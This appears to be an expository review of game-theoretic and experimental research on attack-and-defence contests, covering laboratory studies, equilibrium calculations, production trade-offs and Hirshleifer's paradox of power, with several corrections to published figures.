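De Dreu and Gross proposed that people generally invest less in attack than in defence and that "attack often fails". A commentary on their article, *Do people always invest less in attack than defense?*, objected that this may depend on the stakes and costs the experimenter chooses. The formulas support the objection. An attacker who can afford the full-security level wins more than half of all contests once κ passes about 1.6. Past about 1.8, a greedy attacker also spends more than the defender. An attacker whose high κ comes from cheap weapons never spends more than the defender, because its strength costs less.

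How often the attacker fails depends on whether we count contests in which it doesn't attack. In the equal contest, the attacker wins a minority of all contests, but more than half of the attacks it makes succeed. The share of attacks that succeed is at least half at every κ, as long as the attacker has enough money. In the two-choice game this share is K/S, which can be anything between zero and one. It is highest when an attack costs nearly as much as it could bring in, because defenders then rarely defend.

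The distinction matters for the field evidence. De Dreu and colleagues say that archival studies of warfare by revisionist states and of hostile takeovers mirror their theoretical success rate of 30%. But records of wars and takeover bids would normally contain only actual attacks, and in the equal contest 58% of those would succeed. A 30% success rate among actual attacks would fit an attacker with κ = 1 and about 42% of the defender's wealth, or many other combinations. Without a measure of stakes and resources, the match between the theoretical and archival rates is weak evidence for the theory.

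### A laboratory test

Holt and Palfrey (2022), in *Bilateral Conflict*, tested whether people really leave their behaviour unchanged when their own payoffs change, using 96 University of Virginia students. In their game, the attacker always attacks and chooses between two methods, while the defender simultaneously chooses which one to prepare for. The attacker earns more when the defender has prepared for the wrong method, and the defender loses whatever the attacker earns.

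The second method always earned the attacker 7 against the wrong defence and 4 against the right one, in units of ten cents. The first method had a weak and a strong version, and the strong version earned 12 against the wrong defence and 6 against the right one. For half the students, the weak version earned 8 and 2, so the strong version added 4 to each payoff. For the other half, the weak version earned 6 and 3, so the strong version doubled each payoff. Each student kept the same role and opponent throughout and played 20 rounds with each version. Half the sessions began with the strong version.

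The equilibrium predictions are unintuitive. The attacker must choose the first method just often enough to leave the defender indifferent between preparing for it and preparing for the other, and the defender cares only about the difference that the right preparation makes. Adding 4 to both of the first method's payoffs does not change that difference, so the attacker should use the method as often as before. Doubling both payoffs widens the difference, so the attacker should use the method less.

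| Version of the first method (wrong defence / right defence) | Predicted use | Observed use | Predicted defence against it | Observed defence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (8 / 2) | 33% | 33% | 44% | 59% |
| Strong (12 / 6), same students | 33% | 59% | 89% | 81% |
| Weak (6 / 3) | 50% | 49% | 33% | 34% |
| Strong (12 / 6), same students | 33% | 63% | 89% | 83% |

Attackers used a method more when it became stronger. In the first group, use rose in 18 of the 24 pairs, stayed level in three and fell in three. In the second, it rose by 14 percentage points, where theory predicted a fall of 17. Defenders moved in the predicted direction in both groups, but in the first they moved only half as far as predicted, from 59% to 81% instead of the equilibrium's 44% to 89%. An attacker whose opponent under-reacts is right to use the stronger method more.

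Holt and Palfrey explain the results with quantal response equilibrium, a modification of Nash equilibrium in which players hold correct beliefs about each other but make mistakes, less often when the mistakes would lose them more. Players choose at random when λ, which measures their precision, is zero, and their play approaches the Nash equilibrium as λ grows. With λ = 0.7, a single value fitted to all the data, the model predicts that the first group uses the first method 36% and 59% of the time, and the second group 41% and 59%. Fitting λ to the same choices helps the model match the observed levels. However, the model predicts the direction of the first group's change at any precision and with any smooth response rule. It predicts the second group's increase only if players are imprecise enough.

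As a more demanding check, they treated the second method's payoffs of 7 and 4 as unknown and estimated them from the players' choices, as a researcher with field data would have to. The quantal response model gave 7.1 and 3.7. The Nash model gave 7.6 and 3.1, and a statistical test rejected the true values. Researchers who use the Nash equilibrium to infer the stakes of real conflicts could make similar errors.

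Field evidence fits the Nash prediction better, at least roughly. Holt and Palfrey discuss a study by Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Michael Gibilisco of rebel attacks on African oil facilities. Suppose there are two targets, a refinery and a stretch of pipeline, and the refinery is worth three times as much to both sides. In equilibrium, the government guards the refinery three-quarters of the time and the rebels attack it one-quarter of the time. The rebels did tend to strike the less critical pipelines. However, the data can't easily distinguish Nash from quantal response behaviour, because nobody observes the rebels' payoffs.

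The same correction can be applied to the two-choice contest. A player with a precision of 2 picks an option that is better by one unit 88% of the time. If both players have this precision, raising the attacker's prize from 2 to 3 increases the attack rate from 50% to 60%, whereas the Nash equilibrium rate stays at 50%. The defence rate also reaches 60%, below the Nash prediction of 67%. Successful attacks barely change, falling from 25% of rounds to 24%, compared with a fall to 17% in the Nash equilibrium. The precision of 2 is an assumption, and more careful players would come closer to the Nash figures. But when players make mistakes, a more valuable target draws more attacks, and the defender's response offsets less of the danger than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

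## How people attack and defend in experiments

In laboratory versions of the ten-unit contest, attackers and defenders each spend more than 6 units, the equilibrium maximum, about a third of the time.

### Two players and ten units

De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *On Being Unpredictable and Winning*, pooled nine experiments on the contest, with 650 participants. In every round, each player had 10 units. Both players chose how much to spend at the same time, then learned what the other had spent. In five experiments, with 276 people, players met a new opponent in each of 30 or 60 rounds. In the other four, with 374 people, the same two players faced each other for between 20 and 90 rounds. Players were paid small amounts of real money. In the longest experiment, they took home their earnings from five randomly chosen rounds, worth €7.40 on average.

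In an experiment with fixed pairs, reported in *Modulating prefrontal control in humans reveals distinct pathways to competitive success*, De Dreu, Kret and Sligte had 18 men play 40 rounds in each role in each of three sessions. Neither side spent anything in 10% of the rounds.

The table compares these results with the equilibrium. The win rate comes from the three experiments with changing opponents that De Dreu and Gross combined in 2019. The shares above 6 are averages across the nine experiments, weighted here by number of participants.

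| Measure | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack, out of 10 | 2.62 | 4.40 |
| Average defence, out of 10 | 3.38 | 5.24 |
| Attackers' choices above 6 | none | 32% |
| Defenders' choices above 6 | none | 34% |
| Rounds in which neither side spends anything | 4% | 10% |
| Contests the attacker wins | 34% | 34% |
| Combined wealth destroyed | 30% | 46% |

The shares above 6 vary widely between experiments, from 17% to 50% for attackers and from 9% to 55% for defenders.

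Spending this much loses money. An attack of 7 makes a profit only against a defence of 0, 1 or 2, and an attack of 3 would have beaten all of those. An attack of 10 can never make a profit.

Heavy defence is harder to judge, because a defender might reasonably spend more when attackers do. But a defender who spends 8 keeps at most 2 units, while one who spends 6 keeps 4 units if the attacker spends 6 or less. Spending 6 is therefore better on average if at least half of attackers' choices are 6 or less, as they were in all nine experiments. A very cautious defender might still prefer a safe 2 units to a risky 4, but caution cannot explain spending 10, because that leaves the defender with nothing, the same result as being defeated.

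The equilibrium prediction is also only partly right about the pattern of attacks. According to Rojek-Giffin's *Computations in the social brain* (2021), attackers in equilibrium fight less often than defenders but use more force when they do, averaging 4.36 units to defenders' 3.75. In De Dreu and Gross's experiments, attackers did fight less often, but with about the same force as defenders.

### What the extra defence bought

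In the experiments that De Dreu and Gross pooled, defenders spent 1.9 units more than in equilibrium and attackers spent 1.8 more. The two increases offset each other, so defenders survived 66.4% of contests, almost exactly the equilibrium rate. But defenders ended up poorer, because a defender who spends 5.2 units on average and survives two contests in three ends with at most 3.2 units on average, compared with 4 in equilibrium.

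Individual defenders gained safety by spending more than others. In all five experiments with changing opponents, defenders who often spent more than 6 tended to survive more often, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.71. Among attackers, the correlations between heavy spending and winning were between 0.83 and 0.92. But an opponent who meets a player only once can't know how much that player usually spends. The heavy defenders survived because they stopped more attacks, and there is no sign that their spending discouraged any.

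When the same two players stay paired, the attacker can learn from earlier rounds. De Dreu and Gross followed 35 pairs over 40 rounds and found that attackers spent more when the defender's average spending over the previous three rounds had been low. The attackers who did this most consistently earned the most. Defenders spent more after heavy attacks.

A defender with a record of heavy spending seems to deter attackers. In the experiment by De Dreu, Kret and Sligte, defenders survived 75% to 80% of the rounds in which they spent anything, compared with an equilibrium rate of 69% for those rounds, as calculated for this report. This is some evidence that defence lowers the attacker's win rate when the attacker can learn about it. However, the sample was small and all male, and no experimenter randomly assigned people to fixed or changing opponents.

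### Three attackers against three defenders

In 2016, De Dreu, Gross and colleagues moved the contest from individuals to groups in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*. They divided 276 people into 46 sets of three attackers and three defenders. Each member had 20 units and could contribute any number of them to their group's pool. The rules of the ten-unit contest applied to the two pools, and winning attackers shared the spoils equally. Each set played five ordinary rounds and five rounds with a changed rule, for a total of 92 five-round contests.

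Defenders survived roughly 70% of the time. In the ordinary rounds, attackers won 22.5% of the time, below the equilibrium rate of 32.45%. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* reports almost the same result from a later experiment, in which attackers given a placebo won 22.08% of the time.

The 2016 article reports that attackers spent less than in equilibrium and defenders slightly more, but this comparison appears to mix individual and group spending. The article gives equilibrium averages of 10.15 for attack and 9.77 for defence. The probabilities it lists for a single member's choices imply averages of only about 3.4 and 3.3. Multiplying these by three gives the published figures, which are therefore totals for a group with 60 units.

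The observed averages, about 7.7 units for attack and 10.6 for defence, must be amounts per member, each of whom had 20 units. If they were group totals, defenders in one of the two experiments could not have finished ordinary rounds with only 7.6 units each. Per member, attackers spent more than twice the equilibrium amount and defenders more than three times, and both sides also spend far more than in equilibrium in the two-player game.

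A later study shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* reports that attackers contributed 7.8 units each in a predictable environment, nearly the same as in 2016, and counts this as overspending. Its figures imply a benchmark of 5.4 units per member, the equilibrium for a group that acts as a single player. The study also found that attackers contributed 11.0 units when their own environment was unpredictable, while defenders mostly responded to what the attackers did.

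Under the corrected comparison, defenders in groups exceeded their predicted contributions by more than attackers did, which changes the conclusion about extra defence. In equilibrium, the two sides contribute about the same, but in the experiments each defender contributed nearly 3 units more than each attacker, and attackers won about ten percentage points less often than predicted.

De Dreu and colleagues tested two possible reasons why attacking groups did so badly. In the first experiment, members could pay to punish others in their own group. Punishment raised contributions to attack but not to defence, and cut the share of attackers who contributed nothing from 23% to 13%. Attackers still did not win more often. In the second experiment, group members chose their contributions in turn, after seeing what earlier members had given. This barely changed total contributions, but attackers'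 success rate rose from 20% to 35%. Attackers' contributions also became more alike, although this effect disappeared in the last round.

Experiments with groups can show that the defender's advantage survives when several people share the cost and the spoils, but not how much a lone attacker wants to win. A group member who contributes nothing may be peaceful, or may be hoping that the other two will fight. Groups also have to coordinate, which a lone attacker does not. Attacking groups that moved in sequence won about as often as lone attackers do, which suggests that poor coordination accounts for much of the gap between the 22.5% and 34% success rates, although only 22 sets of players tested this.

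### Hunting, takeovers and interstate disputes

The same article compares its laboratory groups with three kinds of real-world conflict. The researchers chose studies of mammals that hunt in groups and whose prey mostly fights back, and found that about a third of 1,382 hunts succeeded.

For hostile takeovers, in which a bidder persists after the target company has refused an offer, the researchers combined three sources. Bidders succeeded in 85 of 243 attempts (35%) by large American corporations in the 1980s, 336 of 952 (35%) in an international sample, and 235 of 442 (53%) in the newspaper industry, or 40% overall. The researchers suggest that newspaper bids did better because smaller companies often lacked defences such as the poison pill, which makes a takeover more expensive by letting other shareholders buy new shares at a discount. This is the only part of the comparison where differences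 in defence might explain differences in success, but the researchers did not test that explanation, and small companies differ from large ones in other ways.

The interstate figures come from the Correlates of War project, a database of disputes since 1816. States seeking change won or gained a compromise in 239 disputes and failed in 1,057, while 260 had unclear outcomes. Leaving out the unclear cases gives a success rate of 18%. Counting them all as successes gives 32% (499 of 1,556), not the 38% stated in the article. The midpoint of the two rates is 25% instead of the published 28%, and De Dreu and Gross also gave 25% in 2019.

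Most of the failures, 985 of them, were stalemates, which the contest's rules count as successes for the defender because the attacker gains nothing. But among disputes with a clear victor, the state seeking change won 163 and the defending state 72. These records are a poor guide to who wins when both sides fight to a decision.

The three success rates resemble the laboratory rates, but the laboratory rates also count rounds without an attack, so the match is only weak evidence that the same process produced both.

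### Why both sides overspend

De Dreu and colleagues' 2021 article on political games groups the possible explanations for how people attack and defend into preferences for things other than money, limited ability to work out a good choice, and mistaken beliefs about the opponent. Love of winning and dislike of losing need to be considered separately because they affect attackers and defenders differently.

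De Dreu, Giacomantonio and colleagues (2019) found in *Psychological Constraints on Aggressive Predation in Economic Contests* that people who cared more about others' welfare, or who had more empathy, attacked less often and less forcefully. Neither trait predicted spending on defence. *Oxytocin tempers calculated greed but not impulsive defense in predator-prey contests* (2015) reports an experiment in which men received either a placebo or oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have linked to concern for others. Oxytocin reduced spending on attack but did not change spending on defence.

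This helps explain why some attackers are milder than others, but not why players overspend on average, because people who care about their opponents should attack less than the equilibrium predicts. This kind of explanation would account for overspending only if a typical player enjoyed harming the opponent, and neither study shows that.

*Limited deliberation* also changes how people attack, though the evidence is inconsistent. In the 2019 study, people who decided faster, or who had first done mentally tiring tasks, attacked with more force but no more often. People who took longer won less often but ended with more money. In the brain-stimulation study, De Dreu, Kret and Sligte found almost the reverse. They applied magnetic pulses to a region at the front of the brain involved in restraining impulses and reading other people's intentions. When they dampened the region, attackers struck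 more often than after a sham treatment, won more and earned more. When they stimulated it, attackers struck no more often but chose moments when the defender had recently lowered its guard, which also raised their earnings. Neither treatment changed defence.

The results may conflict because the 2019 study used changing opponents and the stimulation study used fixed pairs. Chance may also explain the conflict, since there were only 18 treated men and several effects were just under the usual threshold for significance. The two studies agree only that making people think less or more has no measurable effect on defence.

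Attacking may also take more strategic reasoning than defending. Rojek-Giffin fitted a model in which a player at level 1 assumes that the opponent chooses at random, a player at level 2 assumes that the opponent is at level 1, and so on. In an experiment where 27 men each played 60 rounds in each role, level 4 best fitted their choices as attackers and level 3 best fitted their choices as defenders.

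Mistaken beliefs show up most clearly in defence. In Romano and colleagues' study of 51 countries, players knew which country their opponent came from but got no feedback on results. They spent 54% of their units, compared with 30% in equilibrium. The more a country's citizens spent on attacking foreigners, the less foreigners tended to spend on defending against them (a correlation of −0.44 across countries).

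Defenders spent more against people from richer countries and from countries with a long record of interstate disputes, but neither characteristic predicted how hard those people attacked. People in countries with weaker legal and democratic institutions spent more on attack.

This is good evidence that defenders misjudge which opponents are dangerous, but weaker evidence that they overestimate danger in general. The study infers beliefs from spending, assuming that someone who correctly foresaw an attack would match it. That is true of a single known attack, but when attacks vary unpredictably, matching the average is not necessarily the best response. Average spending on defence can therefore differ from average spending on attack even if nobody held a false belief.

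To measure expectations more directly, De Dreu and colleagues showed 200 people five rounds from real pairs in their 2024 article and paid them to predict the sixth. The predictions were exactly right about a quarter of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess, and exceeded actual spending by 0.37 units on average. If the players themselves made errors of that size, the errors would be too small to explain 1.9 extra units of defence. But the predictors were onlookers who had nothing to fear from an attack.

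In 2025, *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* used the same ten units and asked players directly about the competition they expected. Either player in its contest can take what the other has left, so spending may be attack, defence or both. The results can therefore help to measure players' beliefs, but they cannot confirm or overturn the earlier findings on how attackers and defenders differ.

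*Joy of winning* should raise both attack and defence because, like greed, it makes heavier defences worth beating. De Dreu and colleagues favour this explanation. The attackers who varied their spending most won more often but did not earn more. In a study of 27 men, those with higher testosterone before the contest made more extreme and more variable attacks, though their average attack was no higher. The researchers measured testosterone but did not change it, so the study cannot show that it caused these differences.

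Attackers' joy of winning cannot by itself explain the results, according to a rough calculation that uses the formulas from the hidden-defence contest and treats money as divisible. Defenders would spend the observed average of 5.2 units only if a victory were worth an extra 4.2 units to the attacker. But attackers who valued winning that much would spend 6.7 units on average and win 69% of contests, whereas attackers in the experiments spend 4.4 and win about a third.

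*Loss aversion*, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, should make defenders more determined than attackers. De Dreu and Gross take this idea from Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam (2018) and use it to explain why people spend less on attack than on defence. But even if players cared only about money, defenders would spend 0.76 units more than attackers in equilibrium. The gap in the pooled experiments is 0.83, which leaves almost nothing for loss aversion to explain. In the cross-national study the gap was only 0.08, much smaller than in equilibrium.

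Loss aversion may still matter in combination with joy of winning. Suppose the defender values surviving at 2.8 units beyond the money it keeps. Like a defender's caution, this makes attacks rarer in equilibrium without changing defence. If the attacker also values winning at an extra 4.2 units, the model reproduces the observed averages for both sides and gives a win rate of about 44%, which is closer to the real figure but still too high. The two values were chosen to match the two averages, so that match is not evidence in itself.

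Mistakes are a simpler possible explanation, and they affect both roles. Someone choosing at random from 0 to 10 would spend 5 units on average and more than 6 about 36% of the time, close to what people do in either role. Random players would be far more erratic than real ones, though, and attackers would win 45% of contests. Players who respond to incentives but make frequent mistakes, as in Holt and Palfrey's experiment, would fall between random choice and the equilibrium. Because the equilibrium averages are well below 5, such mistakes raise both attack and defence, which could explain why the extra spending doesn't change the attacker's win rate.

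## Contests decided partly by chance

In the ten-unit contest, one extra unit of attack can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Real contests are less predictable, because a smaller force sometimes wins and a burglar sometimes gets past an expensive lock. Under the ratio rule, an attack of 6 against a defence of 5 wins only 55% of the time. Extra defence always improves the defender's odds, but an attacker who spends anything still has some chance of winning.

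### Attack, defence and production

Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, apply this rule to an attacker and a defender who each divide their wealth between fighting and producing goods. Each unit of wealth not spent on fighting becomes one unit of goods, with no fixed cost to start producing, so production works just like keeping money in the earlier contests.

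The attacker has wealth E_A and buys x units of fighting strength at a cost of c_A each. The defender has wealth E_D and buys y units at c_D each. They choose at the same time, and a winning attacker takes all the defender's goods. Their average payoffs are

attacker: E_A − c_A x + (E_D − c_D y) × x/(x + y)

defender: (E_D − c_D y) × y/(x + y).

If neither side spends anything on fighting, both keep what they have.

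The attacker should add strength until the last unit raises its expected spoils by exactly what that unit costs. Its best response to a defence of y is therefore

x = √(y(E_D − c_D y)/c_A) − y,

or zero if this is negative. The defender's best response to an attack of x is

y = √(x² + x E_D/c_D) − x.

Under this formula, the defender never spends more than half its wealth, no matter how strong the attack is. Beyond that point, the goods it would give up are worth more than the improvement in its odds.

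The next table shows a less obvious property of the attacker's formula, for a defender with 100 units and costs of 1 on both sides.

| Defence | Attacker's best attack | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 17 | 77% |
| 15 | 21 | 58% |
| 28 | 17 | 38% |
| 40 | 9 | 18% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

A light defence draws a heavier attack than almost no defence. An attacker facing 1 unit needs only a token force, while one facing 15 units needs a much larger force to compete for a prize that is still large. Further spending reduces both the prize and the attacker's odds until attacking isn't worthwhile. The attacker's chance of winning falls with each increase in defence in the table, so even the first few units make the defender safer, although they provoke a bigger attack.

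### The equilibrium in which both sides produce

In equilibrium, each side's choice must be the best response to the other's. For the defender, this means that if it spends a share s of its wealth on defence, the attacker's chance of winning must be s/(1 − s). A winning attacker takes the remaining 1 − s, so on average the defender loses s to attackers, as much as it spends on defence, and ends with 1 − 2s.

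Putting this into the attacker's condition gives (1 − 2s)² = s(1 − s)/κ, where κ is the motive-to-cost ratio, here c_D/c_A. The solution is

s = ½ × (1 − 1/√(1 + 4κ)).

The defender ends with 1/√(1 + 4κ) of its wealth. Making the attacker greedier has the same effect on this share as making it better armed, as long as the attacker can afford the attack.

The table shows three cases, each with the defender's wealth set to 100 and its cost of defence set to 1. The last column gives the defender's average result against the same attacker in the winner-take-all contest with hidden defence.

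| Attacker's cost per unit of strength | κ | Defence spending | Attack spending | Attacker wins | Defender ends with | Same, winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 15 | 12 | 17% | 71 | 78 |
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 17 | 38% | 45 | 37 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 38 | 15 | 61% | 24 | 2 |

Chowdhury and Topolyan's printed formula for the attack does not satisfy their own conditions for a best response, so the table uses the attack that does. At equal costs, the formula gives an attack of 31 against a defence of 28, for an average profit of 7, but an attack of 17 would earn 11. For the same defence spending, the formula gives win rates of 41%, 53% and 67%, which are higher than those in the table.

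The correction strengthens one of the paper's main results, which explains why defenders often fight harder than attackers without assuming that people hate losses. In the paper, this happens when the defender's cost of strength is less than three-quarters of the attacker's. With the corrected attack, it happens whenever the defender's cost is less than twice the attacker's. When their costs are equal, the defender buys 28 units of strength and the attacker buys 17.

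Unlike in the winner-take-all contest, both sides choose fixed amounts and the attacker attacks every time. The defender can be predictable because an attacker who knows that the defence is 28 cannot win for certain by spending 29. Since the attacker always attacks, defence spending reduces the size and success of attacks but not their number.

The attacker also makes an average profit of 11 units when costs are equal, whereas it only breaks even in the winner-take-all contest. The defender is better off too, because the two sides waste less on fighting. The defender is worse off only against weak attackers (κ below about 0.63), which it could have kept out by spending less if the higher spender always won.

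### Attackers who spend everything

At equal costs the attacker wants to spend 17 units against a defender with 100, whether it owns 20 units or 200. If it owns less than 17, it can't afford that attack and puts everything it has into fighting. Chowdhury and Topolyan call this the corner equilibrium. The general condition is that the attacker's wealth is no larger than the amount it would spend if money were plentiful:

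E_A ≤ (c_A E_D/2c_D) × [(c_A + 2c_D)/√(c_A(c_A + 4c_D)) − 1].

The published version has separate conditions for the two equilibria, which leave a gap where neither exists, from 17 to 31 units of wealth in this example. With the corrected attack, the gap disappears and a single threshold separates the two cases.

In one of their examples, an attacker has 1 unit, a defender has 8, and all costs are 1. The attacker spends its whole unit, and the defender's best response is to spend √(1 + 8) − 1 = 2. The attacker wins one time in three and takes the defender's remaining 6, so it ends with 2 on average, twice what it started with.

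Chance greatly helps poorly funded attackers. Under the ratio rule, an attacker with 10 units facing a defender with 100 wins 30% of contests, even though the defender spends 23. In the winner-take-all contest, the same attacker would win about one contest in 200, because the defender could match the attacker's whole budget. Which rule applies therefore matters more for a defender facing small groups than for one facing an equal.

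Chowdhury and Topolyan apply the corner equilibrium to bandits, small armed groups and criminal hackers, who live entirely off what they take. They use the war in Ukraine to illustrate the equilibrium in which both sides produce. In 2024 Ukraine spent 34% of its national income on its military and Russia spent 7.1%, which they say fits a defender who exerts more effort. But the model's result is about amounts, not shares of income, and Russia spent more in total, $149 billion against Ukraine's $64.7 billion. Under the payoffs above, the attacker always spends less than the defender. The figures would fit only if Russia valued what it could seize at more than twice its worth in Russia's own money, or if something outside the model, such as foreign aid to Ukraine, accounts for the difference.

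### The defence that would stop every attack

Against a defence of y, the first small unit of attack gains the attacker (E_D − c_D y)/y. It is not worth buying if this is less than c_A, which happens once the defence reaches

y = E_D/(c_A + c_D).

To deter the three attackers in the table, whose costs are 4, 1 and 0.25, the defender would have to spend 20, 50 and 80 of its 100 units, respectively. When the two players' costs are equal, the defender must spend half its wealth, the same amount that makes an attack pointless in the winner-take-all contest.

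When the two sides choose at the same time, a defence of 50 units cannot last. If the attacker is going to spend nothing, the defender would rather spend nothing and keep 100 units than spend 50 and keep 50. But if the 100 units were undefended, attacks would resume. In equilibrium, the defender spends 28 instead of 50, and some attacks succeed. The result is different when the defender's spending is visible and fixed before the attacker decides, because the defender cannot cut it afterwards.

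### Why the ratio rule rules out peace

Under the ratio rule, peace cannot be an equilibrium. If neither side arms, an attacker who spends a penny accounts for all of the fighting effort and wins everything. An outcome in which only one side arms is not an equilibrium either, because that side could cut its spending almost to zero and still win.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe where the ratio rule comes from. Suppose each side's performance in battle is its spending multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the better performance wins. If luck follows an exponential distribution, each side's chance of winning is given by the ratio rule. An unarmed side always loses to an armed one because zero multiplied by any amount of luck is still zero.

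Now suppose that luck is added to spending instead. An unarmed side can still get lucky, and a tiny force barely shifts the odds. Another standard distribution then gives the logistic rule, in which a side that spends x against y wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−η(x − y))).

The chance of winning depends only on the difference in spending, so economists call this a difference-form contest. The parameter η (eta) measures how strongly that difference affects the chance of winning. With η = 0.1, a side that spends 10 units more than its opponent wins 73% of the time.

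Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) called the ratio model's inability to produce peace or one-sided submission a "crucial flaw", since both are common in the world and the difference rule allows both. But under the difference rule, a lead of 10 counts the same whether the forces are 10 against 0 or 1,010 against 1,000, which is hard to believe of real armies. The ratio rule gives very poor attackers too much chance of success, since an attacker with 1% of the defender's wealth wins a tenth of all contests.

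### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Hirshleifer found only the equilibria in which both sides choose fixed amounts of strength. Ewerhart (2021) found the rest in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*. In the contest, two sides compete for a prize that each may value differently, and a unit of strength costs 1. Ewerhart proved that for a broad class of luck distributions, including the logistic, each contest has exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms.

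With η = 0.1, the first unit of spending raises a side's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points when neither side is armed. This is worth the cost only if the side values the prize at more than 40. The examples below start from this threshold and were calculated for this report from Ewerhart's conditions.

| Value to the stronger side | Value to the weaker side | Outcome | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends |
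|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | Peace | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 45 | Submission | 21 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | Insurgency | 21 | 0 in 96% of contests, 31 in the rest |
| 100 | 60 | War | varies at random | varies at random |

- **Peace** requires that neither side values the prize above the threshold.
- **Submission** can occur even when the weaker side's value is above the threshold. A side that values the prize at 45 would arm against an unarmed opponent, but not against one that spends 21.
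- **Insurgency** begins when the weaker side finds an occasional heavy attack just worth making. The stronger side spends the same amount every time, while the weaker side mostly stays out but sometimes spends more than its opponent. If the stronger side comes to value the prize more, attacks become rarer but no smaller.
- **War** means that both sides vary their spending unpredictably, as in the winner-take-all contest.

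If technology makes weapons cheaper for both sides, the effect is the same as if both valued the prize more, and peace can turn into war. If it makes them cheaper only for the weaker side, submission can give way to insurgency and then to war. More luck reduces conflict. With η = 0.04, the threshold rises to 100, and all four examples in the table end in peace.

Ewerhart concludes that advances in weaponry tend to start conflicts and only sometimes end them. He illustrates the transitions with historical cases, from the arming of Native Americans through the fur trade to the atomic bomb, but he did not test the model against data. The middle outcomes also depend on the exact form of luck. If luck is uniform, meaning every value within a fixed range is equally likely, insurgency almost disappears, because it can then occur only if the weaker side values the prize at exactly one amount.

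In Ewerhart's model, spending does not shrink the prize, and two unarmed sides each have an even chance of getting it. "Peace" means that neither side finds it worthwhile to shift those odds. A defender who already owns the prize wants to keep all of it, so peace in this sense is not enough.

### How much an edge in spending counts

Decisiveness is how strongly an edge in spending raises a side's chance of winning. The parameter η measures it in difference-form contests, and the exponent m measures it in the family of rules that includes the ratio contest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas call m "effectiveness", and show that two equal sides fighting over a fixed prize each spend a share m/4 of it, for m up to 1, so both sides spend more when the contest is more decisive.

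The same steps as before show how m affects a contest between an attacker and a defender. The defender's condition now implies that its average loss to the attacker equals its defence spending divided by m. The table assumes equal costs, a defender with 100 units and an attacker who can afford any attack.

| Decisiveness | Defence spending | Attack spending | Attacker wins | Attacker's average profit | Defender ends with |
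|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 18 | 10 | 43% | 25 | 47 |
| m = 1 (ratio contest) | 28 | 17 | 38% | 11 | 45 |
| m = 1.5 | 34 | 22 | 35% | 0.4 | 43 |
| Winner-take-all | 37 | 26 | 37% | 0 | 37 |

The defender ends with fairly similar amounts in the first three rows, but loses its wealth in different ways. When a spending advantage has little effect on who wins, defence provides little protection, so the defender spends little and loses an average of 35 units to the attacker. Attackers have the most to gain from such contests. When a spending advantage has a large effect, the defender loses less to attacks but spends more on preventing them.

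When m, which measures how decisive the contest is, exceeds about 1.5, an attacker who always attacked would lose money on average. There is then no equilibrium in which each side spends a fixed amount, and the attacker has to stay out some of the time. Defence reduces the number of attacks only in contests at least this decisive.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that where property is not secure, the poor often take from the rich, because poorer contenders have reason to fight harder.

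In the version in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's review, two sides each divide their own resources between weapons and production. Their output goes into one pot, and the winner of a contest takes it all. Suppose m = 1, the richer side has 140 units and the poorer side has 60. Moving one unit from production to weapons shrinks the pot by one unit, whichever side does it, and at equal spending it improves either side's odds by the same amount. Both sides therefore spend 50 units on weapons, which is half the average of their resources.

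The poorer side has spent 83% of its resources on weapons and the richer side 36%. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 100 units, so the richer side's lead of more than two to one in resources gives it no advantage in expected income. Hirshleifer called this the strong form of the paradox. In the weak form, the income gap narrows but doesn't close.

The weak form appears when the poorer side runs out of money. If the richer side has resources of 160 and the poorer side has 40, the poorer side spends all 40 on weapons and would like to spend more, while the richer side spends 49. The richer side's average income is then 61 and the poorer side's is 49, so a four-to-one lead in resources becomes a lead of about five to four in income.

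Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. If m is raised to 4 in the first example, the poorer side spends all 60 of its units and the richer side spends 75, leaving 65 units in the pot. The richer side wins 71% of the time, slightly more than its 70% share of the original resources. It ends with 46 units on average, down from 50 in the less decisive contest, but the poorer side's average falls further, from 50 to 19.

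In that model, both sides use the same weapons to take and to protect. Only part of the paradox holds in the attacker-defender contest. An attacker with 20 units and an attacker with 200 both spend 17 against a defender with 100, so they have the same chance of winning, but the poorer one spends 85% of its wealth and the richer one 9%.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested the paradox in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, describe the results as support for it. The results are evidence that poorer players fight relatively harder when they could produce instead. But the players could all take from each other, so the experiments don't show how a poor attacker behaves towards a rich defender who cannot strike back.

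Baik and colleagues also tested whether wealth leaves fighting unchanged once a player can afford the equilibrium amount. They put students in groups of three to compete for a prize of 180 tokens under the ratio rule over 25 rounds. Each student had a budget of 90, 180 or 540 tokens per round, the same for everyone in the group. Equilibrium spending is 40 tokens in all three cases.

Students spent 46 on average with the smallest budget, 70 with the middle budget and 46 with the largest. Mistakes could explain the rise, since a larger budget leaves more room to overspend, but they cannot explain the fall. Baik and colleagues suspected that richer players cared less about winning the prize, and tested this by giving another set of students the middle budget plus a fixed payment that they could not spend on the contest. Those students spent less than the others with the middle budget, and about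 as much as those with the largest.

Money therefore affects fighting in two ways that the risk-neutral models leave out. Up to a point, a richer contestant spends more than theory predicts, and beyond that point the prize matters less to it. All three players in each group were equally rich, and none owned the prize at the start, so the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger in a contest between a rich attacker and a poorer defender.

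## Defence that the attacker can see

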